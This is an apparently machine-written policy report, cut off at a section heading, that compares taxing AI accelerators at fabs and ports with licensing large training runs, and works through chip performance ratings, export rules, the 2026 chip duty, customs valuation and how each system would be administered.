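# Taxing AI chips at fabs and ports or licensing large training runs: what each takes to administer

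## The two systems and the points where each one looks

Companies train the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, on tens of thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. These chips, called accelerators, do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. They include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A government that wants to slow or monitor frontier AI can act on the chips or on the training.

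A chip levy is a tax on accelerators that the government collects from the company that makes or imports them. It is an excise if it falls on manufacture or sale and a duty if it falls on import, like the 25% duty that the United States has charged on certain AI chips since January 2026. A training licence is a permission that a developer must obtain before it starts a training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, or before it releases the resulting model. Several laws already use a compute threshold of this kind to decide which developers must report to the authorities.

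### From designer to data center

Accelerators are designed by companies that usually own no factories. Nvidia is by far the largest. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, Nvidia accounted for 67% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google for 18% and Amazon for 11%. The other large designers are AMD and, in China, Huawei. Nvidia and AMD sell to outside customers, but Google and Amazon have designed chips mainly for their own data centers. This is awkward for a tax on sales, because Google can put one of its TPU chips into service without any ordinary sale to a customer.

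The designer sends its plans to a fab, a factory that makes the silicon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. Even if "advanced" includes everything the industry labels as below 14 nanometres, the world had fewer than two dozen such plants in 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses this small number to argue that a register of chips is feasible.

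A chip leaves the fab as a bare piece of silicon called a die. A packager then joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The usual packaging process for accelerators is TSMC's CoWoS, and TSMC controls nearly all the capacity for it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes dies, memory and packaging as the three main bottlenecks in accelerator production.

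The packaging stage is probably the most useful of the three for a tax official. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced dies, since companies such as Apple and Qualcomm order their chips from the same fabs. An official who counted dies would have to pick the accelerators out of a much larger flow, whereas most of the CoWoS line's output is accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that fabrication takes place roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging roughly 8 weeks before, so a packager's records could give a tax office about two months' warning. The line also has few major customers. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*, an analyst's note, estimates that Nvidia alone has secured about half of the CoWoS output projected for 2026.

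After packaging, the supply chain again spreads across more companies. Server assemblers build the accelerators into servers and whole racks, so many accelerators reach a port inside a larger machine. A supply-chain summary that cites Nvidia's partner list includes Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Pegatron among these assemblers. At the port, the importer files an entry summary, the customs form that lists the goods, their value and the duty owed.

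The chips end up in data centers. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon own the most AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI puts Google first because of its TPUs. But a chip's owner and its user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains; they rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which trains its own models, now rents out part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. A chip's user can change from one month to the next without the chip being moved or sold.

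### From chips to a finished model

In a training run, a cluster of AI chips processes a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The size of a run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP, that it takes. This total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations per second each achieves in practice and the number of seconds they run. Laws and proposals often set thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros).

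One imaginary buyer will go through each of the procedures described below. It acquires 100,000 Nvidia H200 data-center accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each, or $3 billion before servers, networking and buildings. It uses all of them for one 90-day training run.

Nvidia rates the H200 at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If every chip ran at that speed, the cluster would perform about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Real clusters fall well short of this because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. If this cluster averages a third of the rated speed, the run comes to about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, passing 10^25 on the fourth day and 10^26 on the thirty-sixth.

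Analysts measure the size of a cluster in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match its rated speed. An H200 counts as one because it has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, though more memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock above 15 million H100-equivalents, of which the example cluster would be less than 1%. OpenAI alone had the use of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The example buyer is a serious developer, but much smaller than the leading ones.

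American chip rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. For the H200 that is 990 times 16, or roughly 15,800. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by bits therefore gives the chip much the same TPP in either format. A plain count of FLOP isn't adjusted for bits, so if the example buyer trained with 8-bit numbers, as large developers now often do, the same chips could perform up to twice as many FLOP in the same 90 days. A tax office can therefore read TPP off a specification sheet, while a licensing office depends on a FLOP total that varies with how the developer trains the model.

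### One event, or ninety days of activity

To collect the levy, officials need to learn of one event per chip, either its sale by the maker or its arrival at a border. Enforcing a licence requires them to know about a training run that goes on for months inside a building. The developer can forecast the run's size from its plans, but nobody knows the exact size until the run ends, because hardware fails, runs restart, and a developer may extend a run that is going well.

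The two systems also register different parties. For the example cluster, a server assembler or a cloud company might pay the duty, while the developer would apply for the licence. The developer may own none of the chips and need not appear in the customs file.

The levy falls on every accelerator in scope, whatever the chip is later used for, and much of that use is not large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computation in 2025 was split about evenly between running finished models for users and doing research and development. Most of the research and development computation, at least in 2024, went to experiments rather than the final runs that produce a released model. A licence for training runs above 10^26 FLOP would cover almost none of the experiments or the running of finished models. The levy's breadth suits a government that wants to make AI computing more expensive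 in general, but the levy would do little to help a government find out who is training the next very large model.

A chip is taxed once and then works for several years, while each large training run needs its own licence. A cluster that lasts four years could fit sixteen 90-day runs, which would mean one levy payment and up to sixteen licences. A new levy also would not apply to the millions of accelerators already in place, whereas a licensing rule can cover runs on old chips from the day it takes effect.

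The levy is simple to administer only while officials can ignore how the chips are used. If a legislature adds an end-use exemption for buyers who plan to use the chips in certain ways, the tax office has to find out what those buyers did with them. It then faces part of the same problem as the licensing office.

### Taxes on computation and on tokens

In public debate, "compute tax" often covers both the chip levy and other taxes, and writers disagree about what it means. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, use it for taxes on computational resources or AI hardware, which would include a chip levy. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, apply it to a tax on the computing power that companies use to train models. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* expects such a tax to count tokens, the small pieces of text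 or other data that a model reads and writes.

The idea became a mainstream proposal in 2026. The economist Anton Korinek said it had grown "much more mainstream in the last three months", according to PYMNTS's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Its supporters want to slow the loss of jobs to AI or replace the revenue from taxes on wages. One of them, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, has proposed using it to fund a universal basic income. The Reason Foundation, the Cato Institute (2026) and ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argue against it. Korinek also opposes it for now, and he and Lockwood liken it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

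Officials would have to administer a chip tariff, a cloud computing tax and a token tax separately, with different paperwork for each. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) also treats them as separate taxes. The tariff falls on importers, the cloud computing tax on the providers and operators of data centers, and the token tax on AI companies and the businesses that use their products.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines what each usage tax would have to measure. A tax on tokens or on paid access to a model covers the use of finished models but misses most of the training that produced them. A tax on purchases of data-center computing covers both, but a company that builds its own data center makes no such purchases and so pays no tax. The legislature could close that gap by taxing a company's use of its own machines. Because that use has no price, the tax would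 have to be a fixed amount per unit of computing, and someone would have to meter the units.

Server hours are the easiest unit to meter, but an hour on a new chip provides much more computation than an hour on an old one. Counting FLOP would be fairer but much harder; *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls on-chip counters the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals. Utilities already meter electricity, but their readings don't show whether the servers were training a model or storing photographs.

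The token bills before Congress show how hard it can be to define the unit being taxed. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which he introduced in August 2026, defines tokens as discrete units of data and ties the rate to unemployment, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Casar expects companies to redefine the token to lower their taxes, so he proposes, in an interview that TaxProf Blog reproduces, to tax whichever is higher, tokens sold or revenue from AI sales. That seems a sound defence against gaming, though it would require two sets of books. Senator Mark Kelly's bill of September 2026 includes a tax on AI usage and charges for "computational processing", which it measures in units of 10 kilobytes of binary data, as the tax columnist Leahey (2026) points out. Kilobytes measure the amount of data, not how much arithmetic went into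 it. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, says in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* that "if you can’t identify the base of a tax, you’re in trouble." Chips are less exposed to this problem because an inspector can count them, although a legislature must still decide which chips are in scope.

A tax on computation would need readings from inside data centers for each customer in every tax period. A licensing office would need much the same readings, and would also have to work out which of them belong to a single training run. A tax on computation therefore requires records more like those for a training licence than those for a chip levy, even if the tax authority collects it.

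### Who bears the cost of running each system

Any such system has administrative costs, which are what the government spends to run it, including salaries, computer systems, inspections and court cases. It also has compliance costs, which are what regulated firms spend to obey it, including lawyers, accountants, record-keeping and staff time. The tax itself is neither, because it is a transfer to the Treasury. If a 25% duty applied to the full price of the example cluster, the $750 million the buyer owed would be a transfer, the customs broker's bill would be a compliance cost, and the salary of the officer who checked the entry summary would be an administrative cost.

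A government can lower its own administrative costs by raising firms' compliance costs. If it requires firms to keep and certify detailed records, it can employ fewer inspectors. A low agency budget is therefore weak evidence that a system is cheap overall.

Faivre and Cen argue that taxes start with an administrative advantage for both governments and firms. Governments already assess, collect and audit taxes, and even small firms already file them with help from an established accounting profession, whereas rules written specially for AI may force a firm to build a new compliance team. The argument is strongest for a duty, because customs officers and brokers already handle every shipment. It is weaker for a tax on computation, because companies would have to report a figure they have never had to produce to an auditor's standard, even if the tax form were familiar. Faivre and Cen also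 list the difficulty of defining and measuring AI among the reasons against taxing it.

A licensing office would start with less administrative machinery, but it might have very few applicants. Epoch AI's explorer of chip users covers just five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm. Licensing officials might handle a few dozen runs a year and spend months on each, whereas customs officers would process a great many shipments quickly.

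## Deciding which chips are taxed, who pays, and what makers must record

Customs officers and tax clerks can process a chip tax quickly only if a few documents show whether a chip is taxable and how much tax is due. The law's drafters decide most of this in advance, starting with the definition of a taxable chip.

### Defining the taxable chip

The United States already uses TPP to decide which chips need an export licence, so a drafter could borrow the definition whole. It stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The formula is:

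TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chip companies count it as two operations on their data sheets, which is why the formula has a 2. The speed printed on the sheet is therefore usually 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

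The export rule bases TPP on a chip's speed on dense data, with no multiplications skipped. Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but that speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Using it would give a TPP of about 31,700, twice the correct figure. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* confirms that the dense speed is 1,979 trillion, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, which matches the result from the 16-bit speed. The H200's 64-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of only 4,288, but the rule uses a chip's highest result.

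The simplest way to base a tax on TPP is to tax every chip at or above a set score. The main threshold in the export rules is 4,800, and the H200 scores more than three times that. Designers can respond to a threshold by building chips that score just under it. The bureau first set performance limits in October 2022 and tightened them a year later because it had learned that chips not covered by the limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

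The export rules now back up the floor with a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the same top category as the H200 if its density reaches 5.92. To keep a chip with a TPP of 4,700 out of that category, a designer would have to spread it over about 794 square millimetres of silicon, close to the largest die that fabs can print in one piece. Even then, the chip would probably land in a lower category for less dense chips. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 falls outside both categories. Ten chips rated at 1,590 have the arithmetic speed of one H200, though the buyer would have to pay to connect them.

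The export rules also exempt chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, which spares most gaming cards. A tax drafter should be wary of copying this exemption, because a company can change how it markets a chip much more easily than it can change the chip.

The January 2026 duty uses two closed bands, each with a ceiling as well as a floor. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a law firm's summary, gives them as 14,000 to 17,500 TPP and 20,800 to 21,100 TPP, each paired with a range of memory speeds. A band lets drafters tax one or two products and leave the rest of the market alone. But a designer can avoid the duty by making a chip either slower or faster than the band covers, and an accelerator with twice the H200's TPP would owe nothing. An importer who copied the sparse speed from Nvidia's sheet would also take the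 H200 out of the band by mistake. With only a floor, the same error would not change whether the chip is taxed.

Nvidia also sells a slower version of the H200, the NVL, with the same memory. Its TPP is about 13,400, so on Nvidia's published figures it falls just outside the band that includes the standard version. A floor suits a government that wants to slow frontier training better than a band does, provided that officials raise it as ordinary chips get faster.

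### Setting the rate

The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation behind the January 2026 duty, sets the rate at 25% of the goods' value, or $7,500 per chip in the example cluster. A legislature could raise the same $750 million with a fixed charge per chip or per point of TPP. The three forms would tax a newer chip differently. In the table, the newer chip is hypothetical, with twice the H200's TPP and a price of $45,000.

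| Form of rate | Levy on an H200 | Levy on the newer chip | Records the tax office needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 per chip | $7,500 | $7,500 | Number of chips; proof that the model is in scope |
| 47.4 cents per TPP point | about $7,500 | about $15,000 | Number of chips; a certified TPP for each model |
| 25% of price | $7,500 | $11,250 | Number of chips; invoices, contracts, discounts, sales between related companies |

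A charge per chip needs the fewest records but taxes very different products the same. Tom's Hardware objected to a reported American plan to make chipmakers match every imported chip with one made in the United States, because a million smartphone processors are not equal to a million high-performance ones. A floor would exempt phone chips, but a flat charge would still push designers to pack more performance into each taxable chip.

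A charge per TPP point removes that incentive, and the tax office doesn't need to know prices. It would keep a register of models and their ratings. Under the export rule, a chip's rating is the highest speed that its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so a company that understated the figure to save tax would also be understating it to customers. But the charge doesn't adjust to market prices. If the price of a TPP point halved, a charge of 47.4 cents would rise from 25% of the price to 50%, and the legislature would have to decide whether it had intended the higher rate.

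A levy set as a share of the price adjusts automatically as prices change, but it is the most open to dispute in an audit. If a designer cut the H200's price by $3,000 and charged $3,000 more for the software and support sold with it, the buyer of the example cluster would pay the same total, but the levy would fall by $75 million. Similarly, when an assembler sells a complete server for one price, somebody has to decide how much of that price is for the accelerators. Auditors can settle such questions only with access to contracts, and their decisions may well be challenged in court.

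### Choosing the taxpayer

There are few fabs to collect from, but a fab's invoice covers only the silicon, not the memory, the packaging or the designer's profit, so a 25% tax on it would raise much less than 25% of the finished chip's price. Most fabs are also outside American jurisdiction. According to the January 2026 proclamation, the United States fully manufactures about 10% of its chips. An excise on domestic manufacture would therefore need a matching charge on imports, or it would mainly penalise domestic production.

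A packager can count the finished chips but doesn't usually set their price, so a charge per chip or per TPP point would suit it better than a percentage of the price. The major packaging lines are also abroad.

The designer knows both the price and the performance, and there aren't many designers. The 2025 export rule lists 33 designers whose statements about their own chips the bureau accepts, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, though many of the 33 do not make AI accelerators. For chips from American designers, the designer is probably the best party to tax. Foreign designers with no American office are harder to reach, so the importer has to pay the tax on their chips. The importer is in the country and already files with customs, but an importer of finished servers may know little about the chips inside.

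Ramzanali lists two chip taxes, a tax on computer equipment that data center operators would pay and a tariff or export fee that importers and exporters would pay. Neither falls on chip designers or fabs. One advantage of the equipment tax over a tax on sales is that it can cover chips that were never sold, since an operator has to install a chip to use it.

### Chips that nobody sells

An accelerator that Google or Amazon builds for its own data centers has no sale price. If an American fab made it, the owner would have invoices for wafers, memory and packaging, but none for the finished chip.

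The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for a low single-digit percentage tax on data centers' gross receipts. A company that runs its own AI service in its own data center has no separate receipts for the computing, so the proposal would calculate a minimum from part of the cost of buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup. The company would pay tax on its actual receipts or this minimum, whichever was higher.

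The staff would apply the method only to very large businesses, such as operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets, or data centers where more than half the services go to a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on them. The staff also want to cover companies that control a data center through financing or guarantees without owning it. A chip levy would need similar language to stop a company from setting up a subsidiary to design its chips and sell them to the parent at a low price.

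The levy on chips that companies design for their own use would depend almost entirely on the markup. If an accelerator as fast as the H200 costs its owner $8,000, counting wafers, memory, packaging and a share of the design work, a 25% markup gives a taxable value of $10,000 and a levy of $2,500. If the tax office instead uses the $30,000 open-market price of a comparable chip, the levy is $7,500. The difference on 100,000 chips is $500 million. The Senate staff propose a markup that reflects "the returns in the technology industry", which competent accountants could estimate very differently. Using the market price seems fairer to Nvidia's customers, who would otherwise pay three times as much tax as Google on the same performance. Google could reasonably answer that it would be taxed on a profit it never earned.

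A charge per TPP point avoids the dispute because the tax office needs only each chip's TPP rating and the number of chips. This is the strongest administrative argument for setting the rate that way.

Chips that a company makes for its own use also have no date of sale. The law could make the tax due when the owner puts the chip into service, but only the owner sees that happen. The date the packager ships the chip is easier to check, since another company records it.

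### Returns, deposits and the medical device tax

Officials have some experience of starting an excise on a technical product. In January 2013 the United States began taxing medical devices at 2.3% of the sale price, though Congress has since repealed the tax. Manufacturers, producers and importers paid it and reported their taxable sales and the tax due each quarter on Form 720, the general federal excise return. Those who owed at least $2,500 for the quarter had to deposit the tax twice a month, and they risked a penalty if they deposited less than 95% of it on time.

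The same procedure would work fairly easily for accelerators. If a designer delivered the example cluster's chips evenly over one quarter, it would make six deposits of $125 million and could be penalized for falling more than $6.25 million short on any of them. At the end of the quarter, it would file a return reporting 100,000 chips and $750 million in tax.

Exports need their own procedure. Under the device tax, a company could sell goods tax-free to a buyer who would export them or use them in further manufacture, if both seller and buyer had registered with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 637. The IRS checked that an applicant was really in the business and had a clean tax history, and aimed to finish the check within 60 days.

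An accelerator designer may sell to a server assembler that hasn't yet decided which racks will go abroad. The assembler can buy the chips untaxed and take over the liability, or the designer can pay the tax and someone can later claim a credit with proof of export. The credit requires matching particular chips to particular export filings. The January 2026 duty avoids that work because it allows no drawback, which is a refund when imported goods leave the country again. This makes the duty easy to administer, but it also makes the United States an expensive place to assemble servers for foreign customers.

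The IRS received far fewer device tax returns than it expected. *The Affordable Care Act* (2014), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the IRS expected between 9,000 and 15,600 returns in the first two quarters and received 5,107. Those returns reported $913.4 million, against an estimate of $1.2 billion. The number of returns fell short by a larger percentage than the money did, so many of the missing filers, if there were any, were probably small.

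The IRS had no register of the companies that owed the tax, so it's hard to say how many there were. Form 637 covered only those that wanted to trade tax-free. For the rest, the IRS used the Food and Drug Administration's list of device makers, which are registered for safety purposes. The list had 16,370 businesses, and the IRS could only estimate that between 4,500 and 7,800 of them might sell taxable devices. The expected number of returns is exactly that range multiplied by two quarters, so part of the shortfall may be due to an error in the estimate.

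The FDA did not collect the taxpayer number by which the IRS identifies a business, which made it harder to match FDA and IRS records. Industry codes on income tax returns were also an unreliable guide to who owed the medical device tax. Of 2,965 businesses that filed for the tax, 2,007 had given a code other than the one for medical equipment manufacturing. Another 5,443 businesses had given that code but had neither filed for the tax nor registered for tax-free sales, and the code did not show whether they should have.

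TIGTA also found 276 paper returns on which the recorded tax did not match 2.3% of the recorded sales. The differences came to $117.8 million, counting errors in both directions. The IRS reviewed about two-thirds of the returns and found no change in the tax owed. The form had no column for cents, so a clerk could enter sales of $1,234,567 as $12,345.67. A decimal point was missing or in the wrong place on 106 of the 276 returns, and another 88 had the same number for tax and sales. IRS computers already rejected electronic returns with this kind of mismatch but did not check paper ones.

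The IRS made a smaller mistake with penalties. It had promised not to penalise late deposits in the first three quarters if companies made a good-faith effort, but it charged 219 of these penalties, worth $706,753. It reversed all of them and sent apology letters to the 86 companies whose penalties were still in place when the auditors pointed them out.

Most of these problems come from having thousands of small taxpayers, while an accelerator excise would have perhaps a few dozen large ones. The tax office could require all of them to file electronically and include a taxpayer number in the register from the start. With so few taxpayers, though, each mistake would cost more. The levy on the example cluster alone equals about 82% of what the device tax recorded in its first two quarters. The tax office would also have some of the IRS's difficulty in listing taxpayers, though less of it, because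 new and obscure designers may never have dealt with the authorities.

### What fabs and packagers already report

For those designers, a tax office could start from the records that export officials already require. The 2025 rule exists because fabs could not be sure what they were making. Earlier guidance had warned them to look closely at any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled performance. A customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts could stop the fab from studying the customer's design file, and even with the file, the fab would have difficulty working out how fast the finished chip will be.

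So the bureau reversed the burden of proof. When a fab or an independent packager wants to export an advanced logic chip, the bureau presumes that it is a data center accelerator above the performance limits. "Advanced" here means made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors that such processes use. This takes in a great many ordinary phone and laptop chips, so the rule offers ways out:

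- The designer is on the bureau's approved list, or has temporary "authorized" status, and states a TPP and performance density below the limits.
- The fab packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted destinations, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packagers gives the same confirmation.

From 2027 a chip without high-bandwidth memory may have up to 35 billion transistors, and from 2029 up to 40 billion. The text gives no figure for 2028, presumably by oversight. A tax floor would need a similar schedule, preferably with a figure for every year.

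Fabs can quickly check a chip against the transistor limit by multiplying the die's area by the greatest number of transistors that their process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process could fit 150 million, any product with less than 200 square millimetres of such silicon would be under the 30 billion limit. The method overstates the real number, so a chip that passes is under the limit. For close cases, the fab or packager can estimate the count from the design file with standard software.

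Designers with authorized status must be based in Taiwan or in a country the bureau trusts, with no parent company in a restricted destination. Each quarter the fab reports their purchases to the bureau, with product names and quantities. It also completes a questionnaire of 21 warning signs, such as a customer with no website, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, or a buyer who pays more than the market price. The rules apply to fabs abroad because they cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A tax collector has no comparable power over a fab in Taiwan, which is a good reason to require records from the fab but collect the tax from the designer or importer.

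The quarterly reports would not be enough for a tax office, however. The bureau designed them to watch unfamiliar customers, so they cover chips from authorized designers but omit the approved designers that account for most accelerators, including Nvidia and Google. To use the reports for a levy, the legislature would have to extend them to every designer and add each model's TPP. The extra work for fabs looks modest, because they must know what they shipped to bill for it. Approved designers and packagers already have to keep records of their applications and agree to visits from American officials.

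Any designer that met the location test and agreed to the reporting was originally to have authorized status automatically until April 13, 2026. After that date, a designer would also have to apply for the approved list, and could keep the status for only 180 days while officials from several agencies considered the application. Six days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) took effect and moved the date to December 31, 2026. The bureau wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications.

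The bureau expected the extension to bring only 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers, but companies and officials evidently could not get through a list of that length in the fifteen months after the original rule. The bureau has not published how long the queue was, so it's unclear whether companies or officials were slower. Meanwhile, designers that the government has not vetted keep their status based on an address and the fab's questionnaire. One that applies on the last day could keep it until June 29, 2027.

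A levy that relied on the same list would need a rule for companies still waiting for a decision. The tax office could tax their chips immediately and refund the money if the chips turned out not to be taxable, which would be hard on a small designer of ordinary chips. Or it could wait for the decision before collecting any tax, but by then some of the companies might no longer exist.

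## Collecting the levy at the port

On January 14, 2026, President Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% duty on AI chips, and importers owed it on chips that entered the country from the next morning. He acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. By comparison, the medical device tax began almost three years after Congress passed it. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which collects duties at the border, could move quickly because importers already file entry summaries, so it only had to tell them which new numbers to put on the form.

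### One shipment of servers

Suppose the buyer of the example cluster orders complete servers from an assembler in Mexico. Each server holds eight H200s, so the buyer needs 12,500 servers. Assume each server costs $300,000, including $240,000 for the accelerators, and the assembler ships 100 servers at a time. Each shipment then contains 800 accelerators and is worth $30 million.

The buyer, or a customs broker it hires, starts by finding the goods in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, the official list of import types with a number and duty rate for each. The January duty covers three of these numbers, all with an ordinary duty of zero. A server would normally go under 8471.50, for computer processing units. Accelerator cards shipped without a server would go under 8473.30, for computer parts and accessories, or sometimes under 8471.80, for other computer units.

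The January duty does not cover heading 8542, which is for bare integrated circuits, as Gastelum (2026) points out in *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, a guide from the customs broker Joffroy. The importer of an H200 that arrived as a finished package, not yet mounted on a circuit board, would owe no duty, even after building it into a server in the United States. This fits the proclamation's aim of bringing that kind of manufacturing into the country. A levy meant to make all accelerators more expensive would have to add 8542, and probably other computer numbers such as 8471.49, which covers complete systems.

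The buyer next checks whether the chip falls within either of the two performance bands on both TPP and memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory. The lower band covers a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, falls within it. Nvidia's older H100 has the same arithmetic speed, but its bandwidth of about 3,350 is too low for the band, so no levy is due on it. AMD's MI325X falls within the upper band, which requires a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200.

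The test applies to each chip, not to the server as a whole. An importer who added up the TPP of the server's eight H200s would get about 126,700, far above both bands, and would wrongly conclude that the server was free of duty.

Finally, the buyer picks one of nine special numbers and enters it beside the ordinary one. Heading 9903.79.01 carries the 25% duty. The other eight carry no extra duty: 9903.79.02 is for goods outside the bands, and 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09 are for chips within the bands that the buyer will put to one of seven exempt uses. According to White & Case, everyone who imports under the three ordinary numbers must choose one, including companies whose goods are nowhere near the bands. One broker's form, Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), applies to any product under the three numbers and requires the signature of the importer of record, the company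 legally responsible for the entry. Far more companies therefore have compliance costs than pay the duty.

### The declared value

Suppose for now that the buyer claims no exemption. The duty applies to the whole server, because the proclamation covers any article under the three numbers that contains a chip within the bands. The buyer owes $7.5 million on each shipment and $937.5 million on the cluster. Taxing the whole server means CBP doesn't have to work out how much of the price is for the chips. But it also gives the buyer a reason to import the accelerator cards separately from the rest of the server, which would cut the duty by $187.5 million, to $750 million.

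Customs law normally starts from the price paid in the sale that brought the goods to the United States. That price can be hard to establish, because a large buyer may purchase the accelerators directly from Nvidia and hand them to the assembler, whose invoice then covers only the other $60,000 of each server. The importer must add the value of the parts it supplied, which customs lawyers call assists. If it left them out, the duty on the cluster would fall from $937.5 million to $187.5 million, and the invoice would still look regular.

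The value also depends on who imports the chips. If Nvidia imported the accelerators itself and sold them only afterwards, the relevant price would probably be the one it paid its manufacturers. If that were $6,000 per chip, the duty would be $1,500 instead of $7,500. Customs law does not count design work done in the United States toward the value, though that work accounts for a large part of an accelerator's price. Google would get the same treatment on imported TPUs if a future band covered them. Customs law therefore already has a way to value a chip that nobody sells, which was the problem the Senate staff faced, but it gives a low value.

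Imports from Mexico illustrate how much the levy depends on the declared value. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), a paper from the technology trade association CCIA, cites Census data showing that Mexico shipped 9% fewer processing units in 2025 than in 2019, but that the average unit was worth about 3.5 times as much. Through August 2026, the number of units fell another 24% from a year earlier, while the value more than doubled. Because each unit is worth more, a single wrong valuation costs the Treasury more than it used to.

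Many goods from Mexico enter at reduced rates or duty-free under the North American trade agreement. Gastelum warns importers not to rely on this, since the 25% tariff applies even to goods that qualify. A company that left the tariff out of its budget for parts from a Mexican plant would be short by a quarter of the parts' value.

### Payment, review and penalties

The importer generally files the entry summary and pays the estimated duty within ten working days of the goods' release. CBP's filing instructions, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, set the order of the tariff numbers on each line: first any duty under Section 301, the law on unfair foreign trade practices, then the Section 232 heading, and last the ordinary number, where the importer reports the value. Importers may not combine duties into one figure, so CBP's computers can check the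 arithmetic on each. The IRS could not do this with paper returns for the medical device tax.

Computers can check whether 25% of $30 million is $7.5 million, but not whether a crate contains H200s or whether the declared price is right. An officer who opened the crate could read the model number on a label and look up its TPP. For most shipments, though, any real check happens later, on paper. CBP may send the importer a request for information before settling the final amount, usually within a year. Importers must keep their records for five years.

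An importer that underpays because of a false statement can face a penalty of up to twice the missing duty if it was negligent, and up to four times if it was grossly negligent. For fraud, the limit is the full domestic value of the goods. If the example buyer carelessly claimed an exemption that did not cover its servers, it would owe $937.5 million in duty and could face a penalty of up to $1.875 billion. Penalties of that size probably do more to deter a large company than the small chance that an officer opens one of its crates, but they would do less to deter a shell company with no assets.

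Foreign-trade zones, which are sites inside the United States that customs law treats as if they were abroad, need their own rule. A company can normally bring parts into a zone, build something from them, and pay the finished product's duty rate when it leaves for the American market. The proclamation blocks this for covered chips by requiring "privileged foreign status", which fixes a chip's classification when it enters the zone, so an importer can't avoid the 25% duty by building H200 cards into a product with a different tariff number.

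The duty does not apply to goods exported directly from a foreign-trade zone, so a company that builds servers for foreign customers could avoid it by assembling them in one. If the company assembles them elsewhere, it pays the duty and cannot recover it on export, because the duty is not eligible for drawback, the 99% refund that customs law normally gives on exports.

### Why chips for China stop in the United States

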